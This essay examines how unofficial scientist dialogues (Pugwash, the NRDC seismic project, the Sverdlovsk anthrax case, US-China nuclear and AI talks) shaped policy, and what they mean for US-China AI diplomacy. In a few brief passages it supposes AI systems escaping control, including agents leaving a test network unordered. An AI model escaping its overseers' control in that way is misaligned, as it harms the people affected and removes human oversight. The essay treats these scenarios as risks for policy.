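Nuclear arms control is the case in the volume closest to AI. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) argued that an American epistemic community did much to create the shared international understanding of arms control. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two armed powers, so leaders based their expectations on theories about causes and on abstract models that experts had built. Leaders today are in a similar position with AI. They have seen smaller incidents, but they rely on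 theory to anticipate what would happen if a system escaped control and did damage on a national scale. This lack of experience gives experts a chance to influence leaders, but it also makes the experts' own mistakes harder to correct.

In Adler's account, the ideas took shape among Americans before they became international. A three-day meeting between rivals can spread an idea but will rarely produce a new one. The state of AI safety research in each country therefore matters for what its scientists can contribute.

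The evidence for the theory is thinner than its fame suggests. Cross (2013) reviewed two decades of work in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* and found that the idea had not developed much since the 1992 volume, and that most research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases can show how experts persuaded a government, but not how often experts tried and failed. Scholars also have more reason to write about a network that changed a treaty than about one that met for ten years and changed nothing.

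### From the meeting room to the ministry

Haas says more about why officials might want expert advice than about the people taking part in a dialogue. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman worked on such dialogue for more than three decades, mainly with Israelis and Palestinians. In his problem-solving workshops, politically influential people from both sides met privately for discussions, not negotiations, guided by social scientists. The organisers asked them first to describe each society's needs and fears, then to think together about solutions that would meet both sides' needs, and finally to discuss the political and psychological constraints on those solutions and how to overcome them.

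A workshop of this kind can correct some mistakes that an exchange of documents cannot. Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to see a rival as more unified than it is. An American who watches two Chinese experts argue over whether AGI is near has some direct evidence that China is less unified than it may seem. A government could stage such an argument, but coaching the experts for hours of unscripted questions would be harder than writing a denial.

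Participants who change their minds in a dialogue may still struggle to influence policy when they go home. Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, recognised that the conditions for changing people's minds may conflict with the conditions for carrying the change into policy. A professor with no official ties is free to think aloud and may change her mind, but she has little access to ministers. An adviser who sees the minister every week can deliver the message, but he has a position to protect and will be slower to admit that the other side has a point. Organisers usually look for people in between, such as former officials, who have a little less freedom than the professor and a little less access than the adviser.

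John Burton, the former Australian diplomat whose work Kelman built on, dealt with the problem by having decision-makers choose the participants, who would then report a solution back to them. This ensures that the message reaches the decision-makers, but it also makes the participants almost envoys, so others start to treat what they say with the same suspicion as official statements.

Kelman later gave a reason to doubt how long the changes last. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, he described "working trust", a practical confidence that the other side wants peace for its own reasons, which doesn't require liking or admiring them. This trust is fragile because it forms alongside the old distrust without replacing it, and the distrust can return in full force when circumstances change. For example, an American and a Chinese scientist might leave a meeting convinced that both countries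 fear losing control of AI, but a new round of chip restrictions a month later could make each wonder whether the other had been sincere.

Kelman thought that deeper change requires each side to stop treating rejection of the other as part of its own identity. This fits Israelis and Palestinians, who claim the same land, better than it fits the United States and China, whose dispute over AI is mostly about power and security. US-China dialogues have also usually lacked the outside guide that Kelman considered important. In one series, which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the American Kettering Foundation began in 1986, a senior participant from each country co-chaired the meetings. Kelman's reasoning about participants and trust still applies to AI, but because of these differences, his results with Israelis and Palestinians are weak evidence for what a meeting of computer scientists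 would do.

In *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, Nadim Rouhana, a social psychologist who organised workshops with Kelman, distinguished between what organisers do in a workshop, what changes in the participants, and what changes in the conflict itself. Researchers can study how a workshop affects its participants, but organisers rarely explain how those participants are then supposed to change the conflict, and many give their goal only as "contributing" to a resolution. Rouhana also warned that the people involved have psychological reasons to overestimate what they achieve. He did not think the workshops were worthless, but he wanted organisers to state in advance which change they expected and how it would come about, so that others could judge whether the explanation was plausible. Most accounts of AI dialogues would not meet this standard, because they describe the goal as "building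 trust" without naming the officials who are supposed to learn something.

How a country is governed partly explains why some ideas succeed there and others disappear. Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist, criticised research on epistemic communities for failing to explain this difference. He argued that outsiders with an idea need access to the political system and then domestic partners who can build a winning coalition. How hard each task is depends on the country's political institutions, how its society is organised, and its settled political values.

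In a country where the state controls most of public life, outsiders have few ways to influence policy. They have to reach the top leadership, because persuading the wider public achieves little. If the leader is open to the idea, policy can change quickly and substantially. In the United States, foreign scientists and their American friends can easily find a senator or an official who will listen, but power is so dispersed that they then have to build a coalition, which may not last. West Germany, with its strong parties and habit of compromise, took up new ideas slowly but kept them. Risse-Kappen found that one set of ideas about East-West security took under four years to affect policy in Moscow and about ten in Bonn, and never caught on to the same degree in Washington.

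This evidence comes from one episode in three countries, and Mikhail Gorbachev's personality may explain as much of the Soviet result as Soviet institutions do. Still, the argument has different implications for Beijing and Washington. In Beijing, it matters most whether any Chinese participant has a route to the Politburo and whether Xi is already inclined to listen. In Washington, participants would need not only a sympathetic official but also allies in Congress, the agencies and probably the companies. A dialogue could therefore leave one government better informed and the other as mistaken as before.

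Risse-Kappen argued that new ideas influenced the Soviet leadership both by persuading it and by giving it respectable reasons for a change it needed anyway, and he thought it impossible to separate the two effects. If a leader adopts an expert's language to justify a decision he has already made, the conversation may have helped the policy without correcting any belief.

### Costly signals, and intentions that change

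Governments can also make themselves believed by doing something that a dishonest government would lose too much by doing. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows when such costly signals can reassure a rival. Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

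Suppose a state offers to delay its largest training run while it and a rival discuss safety rules. A state that truly wants the rules values them at 10 units. A racing state values the rival's trust at only 6, because all it wants is cover while it gets ahead. If delaying means a loss of 3 units, the rival learns nothing from the delay, since both kinds of state would accept that loss. If the loss is 12, neither would. If it is 8, only the sincere state goes through with the delay, so the rival can conclude that the state is sincere. But if the racing state stood to gain 11 from deceiving its rival, it would accept any loss the sincere state would, and the rival could not use a delay to tell them apart. Some observers fear that this is true of advanced AI, because a short period of undisturbed progress might be so valuable.

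Participants in unofficial dialogue cannot send a signal like this themselves, because they don't control the training run, but they can help governments choose one. A government knows what it gives up at home by taking a step, but the other side often does not. American experts might learn that a concession Washington considers painful looks trivial in Beijing, or that Chinese officials would take a less painful one seriously because Chinese engineers could verify it. Although their words alone are weak evidence of intent, participants can also explain a step after their government has taken it, so that the other side doesn't attribute it to a technical delay or a shortage of money.

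Offensive realists doubt that any of this changes much. They are scholars of international relations who hold that states compete for power because no authority above them protects them. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise the position, states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two states that mean no harm end up competing. Intentions can also change. A Chinese scientist may describe her government's present aims accurately, but she can't say what the government of 2031 will intend to do with the chips and models it inherits.

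After seeing checkable evidence, the government in the earlier example lowered its estimate to a 25% chance that its rival was racing. Suppose that each year a country that isn't racing has a 10% chance of starting, and that a racing country never stops. After five years without new evidence, the estimate should be back at 56%, almost where it began. What a government learns about intentions goes out of date, so a single successful dialogue, however honest, helps for only a few years.

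The realist conclusion that reassurance is impossible in principle goes further than this. A government that really assumed the worst would be 100% certain that the other side was hostile, and by Bayes' rule no evidence could change its mind. Governments do not treat everyone this way. Washington doesn't plan against Britain's nuclear weapons as it plans against North Korea's. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it, which counts against the realist conclusion. The experiments are weaker evidence about governments, because the participants were not responsible for a country's survival, and Yoder and Haynes note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

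The objection also applies only to beliefs about intentions. A government can also be wrong about how capable a rival's models are, how a regulation works in practice, or whether an AI agent can leave a test network without anyone ordering it to. If the cranes at a Chinese port shut down overnight, officials have to decide within hours whether they are looking at an attack. Knowing what Washington might want in five years would not help them decide. A Chinese engineer who has discussed escaped agents with American colleagues, and has reproduced such an escape in her own laboratory, could tell them that an accident is possible and which traces to look for in the port's computers.

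## What did scientists' contacts achieve in the Cold War, and when did they mislead?

In 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no way to talk to each other about nuclear weapons. That summer a group of them met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman, paid for the meeting, which began the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs that continue today. Pugwash and the smaller groups that grew out of it provide the longest record of unofficial dialogue between rival states. Some of these contacts probably helped governments reach agreements. But in the 1980s leading American scientists believed and repeated a Soviet lie about an outbreak of anthrax.

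### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists had concluded that these defences would speed up the arms race and make nuclear war more likely. At least two important Soviet members of Pugwash doubted this at first, understandably, since a defence does not seem like a threat.

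To illustrate the American argument with invented numbers, suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the other side's. The victim could still fire back with 100, which should be enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker has a defence that can stop 100 missiles, none would get through. The same defence would hardly help the victim of a surprise attack, because 900 of the 1,000 missiles would still arrive. Each side therefore has a reason to fire first in a crisis. The cheapest remedy is to build more missiles. To get 100 through after such an attack, a country needs 200 surviving missiles, so it must double its force to 2,000. A country that builds a defence because it feels unsafe can end up less safe, which is a simple form of the security dilemma.

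The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of this argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year. He had met American scientists informally in the meantime, and two of them thought those meetings had changed his mind, according to Rani, who re-examined the case in a study for the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of the persuading happened outside the main conferences. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side of a US-Soviet study group on arms control from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) that the conferences brought the scientists together, but that the scientists needed smaller groups like Doty's to affect policy.

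The Soviet participants were powerful people. Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took part in the 1964 conversations and later helped to change their government's position, according to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*. Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, recalled in the interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* that the Academy was partly responsible for Soviet military research.

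In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two missile defense sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 they agreed to cut this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

There is strong evidence that American scientists changed some Soviet scientists' minds, but much weaker evidence that those scientists then changed their government's policy. Rani relies mostly on *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the standard account by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. He showed that the Soviet scientists had ways to reach Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and the officials who handled arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading scientist and a military official on the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence, which caught the leaders' attention. Soviet officials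 sat in on a meeting of Doty's group that December. Almost no record survives of a scientist making the case directly to Brezhnev or his colleagues, though this may not mean much because Soviet archives are so closed.

Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted some arms control success, and they heard the same arguments from American officials during the negotiations. They may also have decided that missile defence did not work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they had already lost faith in the technology and would have signed anyway, or that they still had hopes for it and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. Kubbig is more confident and credits the scientists with a radical change in Moscow's position. The evidence seems to support Rani's view better.

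In this partial success, the Americans brought an argument they had already worked out at home, and the Soviet scientists checked its logic for themselves, so they did not have to take anyone's word about American intentions. Rani found no sign that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its plans or capabilities, or that the meetings made officials trust each other more.

The treaty probably did little by itself to reduce the danger of war, because the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly and neither country was close to building a defence against a full-scale attack. It did help make later agreements easier to negotiate. Rani chose this case because it looked like a big success, so it is better evidence of what unofficial dialogue can do at its best than of what a typical meeting achieves.

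### Instruments near the test sites

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and that the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each explosion to 150 kilotons. Many seismologists disputed both claims.

The charge of cheating depended on geology. Analysts estimate the size of an underground explosion from the size of the seismic waves that distant seismometers record. The rock deep under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens these waves less than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. If, in round numbers, a tenfold larger explosion adds 0.75 to the measured magnitude and the difference in rock adds 0.3, an analyst who ignores the rock will overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test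 of 120 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 300.

American scientists had known about this problem for years. Evernden and Marsh's 1987 Physics Today article, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed it for false accusations of Soviet cheating and said the US government had refused to accept studies from the early 1970s that demonstrated the effect. Conservatives thought the correction was wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adjusted its calculations in 1977 to make violations disappear.

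Unofficial contact offered a way to collect new evidence. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended nuclear tests in July 1985, and Washington declined to join him. That October his science adviser Evgeny Velikhov met the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested that a private group might verify the Soviet halt. Von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that he and Velikhov invited interested organisations to a workshop in Moscow the following May, and that only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was in a position to go ahead.

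The NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 and raised about $1 million in three weeks. On 9 July American and Soviet seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan, and by the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The speed mattered because many members of the Politburo disliked the idea of letting Americans in, and Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go on. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had apologised and said the Americans were already there.

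The scientists knew that they were putting on a demonstration as well as doing research. They wanted to convince people who doubted that distant stations could detect small explosions. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who negotiated the agreement, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that stations outside the Soviet Union could already do this. In 1979 a Norwegian array had detected half a kiloton of chemical explosive from 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake.

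Both governments obstructed the project. In his talk *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), Cochran said the Soviet government resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military officer flew in to seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. The Reagan administration limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days and barred them from the planned American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test in Nevada, which their government would not allow. Cochran complained that American scientists could travel and work more freely in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists could in the United States.

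The scientists could work around the shutdowns by using the stations in Kazakhstan to record American tests. Because Washington knew the size of these tests, the recordings could show how much the rock between Nevada and Kazakhstan weakened the signal. Seismic waves weaken by the same amount in the other direction, so American analysts could then correct their estimates of Soviet tests without recording them up close. Cochran's early results were consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit.

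The best confirmation came in 1988, when the US and Soviet governments each let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves alone to estimate the Soviet test of 14 September at 113 kilotons, very close to the visiting experts' on-site measurements. Their margin of error put the true yield between about 88 and 145 kilotons with 68% probability. They concluded that this supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty.

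The project corrected a false belief, or at least produced good evidence against it. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, credit it with breaking a deadlock between the governments. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes the treaty's ratification in December 1990 to the official experiment, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces that experiment to the general thaw under Gorbachev. The NRDC's stations may have made official visits easier to imagine, since American scientists had already worked near the Soviet site for two years. They did not persuade the Reagan or Bush administrations to stop testing, which continued until Congress forced a halt in 1992, three years after the joint project ended.

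The long dispute over Soviet tests also suggests that better evidence can't settle every disagreement. According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements because they wanted American testing to continue. If van der Vink and Paine were right, some of those who accused Moscow of cheating found the accusation politically useful, and better seismology would not have changed their minds.

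### Did the scientists help to end the Cold War?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and other activists in both blocs influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional armies, from Nikita Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. A few well-placed Soviet scientists carried ideas to leaders who could act on them.

The Gorbachev years give this argument its most vivid support. After Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 that he wanted a shield against nuclear missiles, later known as Star Wars, a committee of Soviet scientists under Velikhov wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by von Hippel. American physicists had once persuaded the Soviet scientists that missile defence was futile, and the committee asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The federation replied that it had not. Richard Garwin, an American physicist,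 explained to the committee the weaknesses of the various American schemes, including how easily an enemy could destroy huge laser stations in orbit. In 1984 the committee advised against building a Soviet copy because decoys and other countermeasures would cost far less. Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in 1985, and the Soviet Union phased out most of its own programmes over the next two years.

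Another common explanation is that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to give way. Scientists' influence better explains why Moscow cancelled programmes that a frightened government might have expanded. Economic decline is harder to rule out, because a country short of money would also choose cheap countermeasures over a large laser, regardless of its scientists' contacts. Gorbachev may also have wanted to end the arms race before anyone advised him to.

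Gorbachev at first refused deep cuts in missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on Star Wars. He dropped the condition in 1987, and von Hippel's own account gives several causes. Congress had restricted the American programme to research, the party adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged Gorbachev to separate the two issues, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had argued in public that Star Wars would collapse under its own weight. The treaty signed that December eliminated 2,611 missiles. Scientists contributed on both sides, but it is difficult to say how much of the credit belongs to their meetings. Von Hippel took part in many of them, so his account is valuable evidence of who said what but less reliable on how much it mattered.

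The scientists probably had more influence on how Gorbachev pursued restraint than on his decision to pursue it. A leader who wants to save money or calm a rival still has to know which weapons he can safely give up. Velikhov's committee could tell Gorbachev, partly because its members had spent years discussing the question with Americans who opposed their government's plans.

Velikhov also used his American contacts to let outsiders inspect sites the Pentagon had described as threats. In 1987 a group of congressmen and journalists visited a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Its location broke the 1972 treaty, and the following year the Soviet government offered to dismantle it. In 1989 von Hippel and others visited a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had presented as part of a missile defence. They found lasers of at most 20 kilowatts, when the United States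 was testing a one-megawatt laser. An American weapons expert who saw the photographs said, "Toys!" The United States had been right about the radar and badly wrong about the lasers, and Americans could not have learned this from Soviet reassurances alone.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had leaked from a military laboratory, which would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the agencies re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city.

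The Central Intelligence Agency asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to help assess the evidence. He had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons, as Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts. He also had reason to doubt official accusations, because scientists had widely discredited Washington's 1981 charge that communist forces in Asia had used a poison called yellow rain.

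Meselson used Pugwash to investigate. In a September 1986 report, he wrote that he had asked Martin Kaplan, its secretary general, to pass on a request to visit the Soviet Union. Kaplan took the request to a Soviet ambassador in July, and in August the Soviet embassy in Washington invited Meselson to talk with scientists at the health ministry in Moscow. They told him the story about contaminated meat. In 1988 the Soviet scientist Pyotr Burgasov brought autopsy records and photographs of the victims to the United States, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

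Several leading American scientists found the Soviet explanation convincing. In September 1988 the Federation of American Scientists, which had worked closely with Velikhov's committee, published *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties*. The paper described the American government's version of the outbreak as largely discredited and accused officials of repeating it every year without addressing the evidence. Throughout this period, the Soviet Union was running a large secret programme to develop biological weapons.

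In 1992, after the Soviet state collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military activity had caused the outbreak. Meselson led teams to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where the victims had been. Their 1994 paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Farther along the same line, farm animals had died of anthrax. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not produce.

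The Soviet records had looked like evidence that made the Soviet account credible. But *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, describes how the secret police had seized the doctors' files and ordered the doctors to keep quiet. A government that controls the files can choose which ones to show. Suppose an American scientist had thought a leak 60% likely, and that an innocent government would produce convincing records 90% of the time and a guilty one with control of the archives perhaps 70% of the time. Seeing the records should then have lowered his estimate only to 54%. Some of the Soviet scientists may have believed what they said, and a colleague who is honest but misinformed is even harder to detect than one who is lying.

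The federation happened to publish its article in the same month that American experts measured the Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan. American scientists were then telling their government that it had falsely accused Moscow of cheating on two treaties. They were right about the nuclear tests and wrong about the anthrax. In both disputes the scientists had similar training and doubts about the Reagan administration, and some of the same Soviet contacts. But they could check the nuclear claim with their own instruments, while for the anthrax they relied on evidence chosen by Soviet officials.

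The US government, including its intelligence agencies, never accepted the meat story. But the deception misled the people a government would ask for an independent opinion, and it made a true accusation look like propaganda. If officials had trusted the scientists more, they would have replaced a correct belief with a false one. Meselson deserves credit for leading the work that proved him wrong, and in that respect he met Peter Haas's standard for an expert whose beliefs follow the evidence. But he couldn't visit the city and correct his mistake until the 1990s.

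### American and Chinese nuclear experts

The United States and China had far fewer contacts on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. American and Chinese scientists began a regular dialogue on arms control in 1988, through the US National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese counterpart group. Twenty years later they published a glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese.

The glossary removed one easily avoided source of error, because the American and Chinese sides often used the same words for different things. To American specialists, "strategic stability" meant that neither side had a reason to strike first or to build more weapons. The Chinese used it for the wider balance of military power. The Chinese military's dictionary defined nuclear "parity" as a condition in which each side could hurt the other, however many weapons each had. An American who heard a Chinese officer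 say that China wanted parity could easily have thought he meant thousands of warheads. No public evidence shows that the glossary changed a decision in either capital.

From 2004 to 2019 American and Chinese experts also held 22 Track 1.5 meetings on nuclear policy, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon paid about $5 million for them, or about $230,000 a meeting. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects assessments from both sides, made after the series ended. Brad Roberts had worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon and taken part in most of the meetings. His co-authors included Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, and Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University.

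The Americans learned that China had a developed nuclear strategy behind its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2008 they learned that Chinese leaders had just reviewed whether to keep that promise, and Chinese experts debated the question in front of them. Yao reports that after several rounds of talks the American team stopped questioning whether the promise was genuine, though they still doubted that China would keep it in extreme circumstances. The Chinese came to see that the United States could refuse to make such a promise without planning to strike first.

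The talks also showed why an American reassurance had failed. Washington kept telling Beijing that American missile defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack, but China planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever missiles survived. If, hypothetically, China had 40 missiles and four survived, a defence that could stop ten would be enough to block its retaliation. Chinese experts had to explain this to Americans, although American scientists had once used the same reasoning to persuade Soviet colleagues that defences were dangerous.

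The experts shared true information and believed each other, but neither government did much with what they learned. According to Roberts, by 2009 the participants had built up a long list of misperceptions and found no leaders interested in correcting them. The United States did not change its reassurances about missile defence. Chinese experts apparently agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official talks, but the Communist Party rejected their advice.

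The Pentagon ended its support in 2019. It had wanted the series to lead to official talks, which never happened, and senior Chinese officers were attending less often. The Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute in Honolulu that organised many of the meetings, lists preparing for official talks among the original aims. Roberts recalls no clear objectives at the start beyond helping each side understand the other better, but he judges the series a success. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official who attended many sessions, thought it had done too little to stop relations from getting worse. Both can be right, since Roberts is judging the series by what the participants understood and Dunn by what their governments did.

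The meetings gave poor warning of the growth of China's nuclear forces. Chinese experts had said that their leaders preferred improving their weapons to building many more, because a large increase would clash with the idea of a peaceful rise. In 2020 Li Bin still wrote that China had no plan to match the American arsenal. In the summer of 2021 American analysts found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert (Santoro, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, 2022). By early 2026 China had about 600 warheads, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) projects 1,000 by 2030.

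The Chinese experts did not necessarily lie. Even 1,000 warheads would leave China well short of the United States, and before the silos appeared, Roberts had noticed that party leaders were considering ideas outside the traditional policy. The experts may have described the old policy accurately without knowing that it was changing. But an American official who had relied on them would still have been surprised in 2021. Washington learned about the silos from satellites, and dialogue could at most have helped to explain them.

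### What could be checked, and who could speak

Dialogue gave the most trustworthy results when visitors could collect evidence themselves. Seismologists recorded waves with their own equipment, and physicists walked through the buildings at Sary Shagan. At Sverdlovsk, the scientists reached the wrong conclusion from documents and corrected it through fieldwork. The American and Chinese nuclear experts mostly discussed intentions and plans, which instruments can't measure. What they learned was useful but could go out of date without anyone noticing.

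The Soviet government chose its Pugwash delegates, watched them, and in the early years hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. The delegates still learned something important about missile defence, because the Americans could speak freely and the Russians only had to listen and think. The anthrax investigation, however, depended on information from people who could not safely tell the truth. A dialogue can therefore teach the closed society more than the open one, even if everyone taking part behaves honourably.

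The Chinese experts fell somewhere in between. They disagreed with one another in front of foreigners about no-first-use and about how many weapons China needed, which most Soviet delegates could not have done. But they said little of substance when Americans asked how China would control nuclear weapons on submarines. Roberts observed that experts from both countries sometimes struggled to decide whether to give the official position or their own opinion.

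The Center for International Security and Strategy's *CISS Holds Seminar on AI and International Security* (2021) reports that Li Chijiang, of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, wanted unofficial talks on defining AI to build on the successful dialogue about nuclear terms. Others at the seminar said this would be harder because researchers disagree about basic words such as "autonomous", the technology is immature, armies have published few examples of how they use it, and countries differ in how much they know about it. Nuclear experts agreed on what a warhead was, even though they argued over the meaning of parity.

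The nuclear series offers little direct experience with AI. Yao includes AI among the subjects it covered, while Li Bin remembers new technologies other than missile defence getting little or no attention. He thought future talks should examine a fear that drives competition over such technologies, that whoever gets them first will pull further and further ahead. If the advantage of being first turned out to be small, he argued, the race would be unnecessary. American and Soviet scientists could use simple arithmetic to answer the equivalent question about missile defence, since both sides could count missiles and estimate how many would survive. American and Chinese AI experts have no similar shared calculation because they do not yet agree on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives.

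## What have the US-China security dialogues on AI produced?

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI in private since about 2018. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run the best-documented series since October 2019. It has produced two glossaries, some policy proposals, and a group of experts who know each other's views well. Participants in this and similar series also say their talks helped restore military contacts in 2023 and made possible a presidential statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. The claim about military contacts is fairly convincing, but the one about nuclear weapons is overstated.

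### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

After a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutes could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up for Brookings, explained his reasons in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of both teams. AI was improving quickly, and people in Washington and Beijing had begun to talk of an arms race. He feared that each country would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended, and that they might drift into a conflict neither wanted. He also hoped that rules on AI would start between two rivals and then spread, as he thought rules on nuclear weapons had.

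By June 2026 the teams had met 14 times, according to Xiao and colleagues. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the meetings as taking place in neutral countries. That fits the later meetings, several of which were in Munich, but the first was in Beijing, and the teams met online during the pandemic. The series had private funding from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

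John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the early rounds. Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, later headed the American team. The 14 people behind the first Chinese glossary include two professors from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The Track 2 label therefore does not quite fit the Chinese side. But such members may also be able to reach the Chinese military more directly than ordinary professors can.

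The teams kept their discussions confidential for more than a year. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) then reported three points of agreement: AI weapons should obey existing international law, people should keep appropriate oversight or control of them, and the two sides should keep talking. These were easy to agree on because both governments already accepted the laws of war in principle. The Chinese experts also proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy. The paper mentioned no agreement about who should decide to launch nuclear weapons.

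Meserole thinks some of the most valuable early work was an exchange of memos on how AI systems fail. If Chinese officers believe the Americans don't understand these failures, they will expect the Pentagon to deploy unsafe systems quickly and will be tempted to cut their own testing to keep up. A detailed American memo on the failures weakens the case for cutting tests, because it is hard to write one without understanding the subject. But the memo can't show that the Pentagon will act on what its author knows. Meserole believes the memos helped participants argue against people who wanted to deploy military AI too early, but he didn't say who those people were or whether they changed their minds.

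The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, who designed many of them, started with simple hypothetical situations and later put Americans and Chinese on the same team. She wrote accidents that either country could have caused, so people could discuss nuclear use and accidental attacks without defending their own government. The two sides took turns choosing the situation, and their choices showed what each feared most. Schneider said the games also revealed where the two sides misperceived each other, but she gave no example, so outsiders can't tell how serious the misperceptions were.

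One difference, over artificial general intelligence (AGI), did come out in public. By January 2025 the Americans had noticed that their Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about it. Lu Chuanying said he did not think current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, replied that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about the question and that some expect AGI soon. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more, because a leader who thinks a system is generally intelligent may let it make strategic decisions. An American official watching this exchange would have learned that Chinese experts disagreed about AGI.

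The experts' proposals are still far from anything governments could sign. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson tried to work out which AI accidents the two countries should deal with first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each accident by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. She suggested instead counting the ways each kind of system could cause a crisis, or starting with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred the second approach, but would also watch newer systems, since an immature technology can suddenly become usable.

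Kahl's reply had the most practical ideas. He wanted the two countries to notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled weapons, agree on standard messages for when such a weapon does something unintended, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He explained that stronger agreements would be difficult because an observer can hardly tell whether a drone carries AI software, and an inspection thorough enough to find out might expose military secrets. Xiao Qian wrote mostly about the security dilemma and American export controls. She thought rebuilding basic trust was the only way forward, while Kahl looked for steps that would work without much trust.

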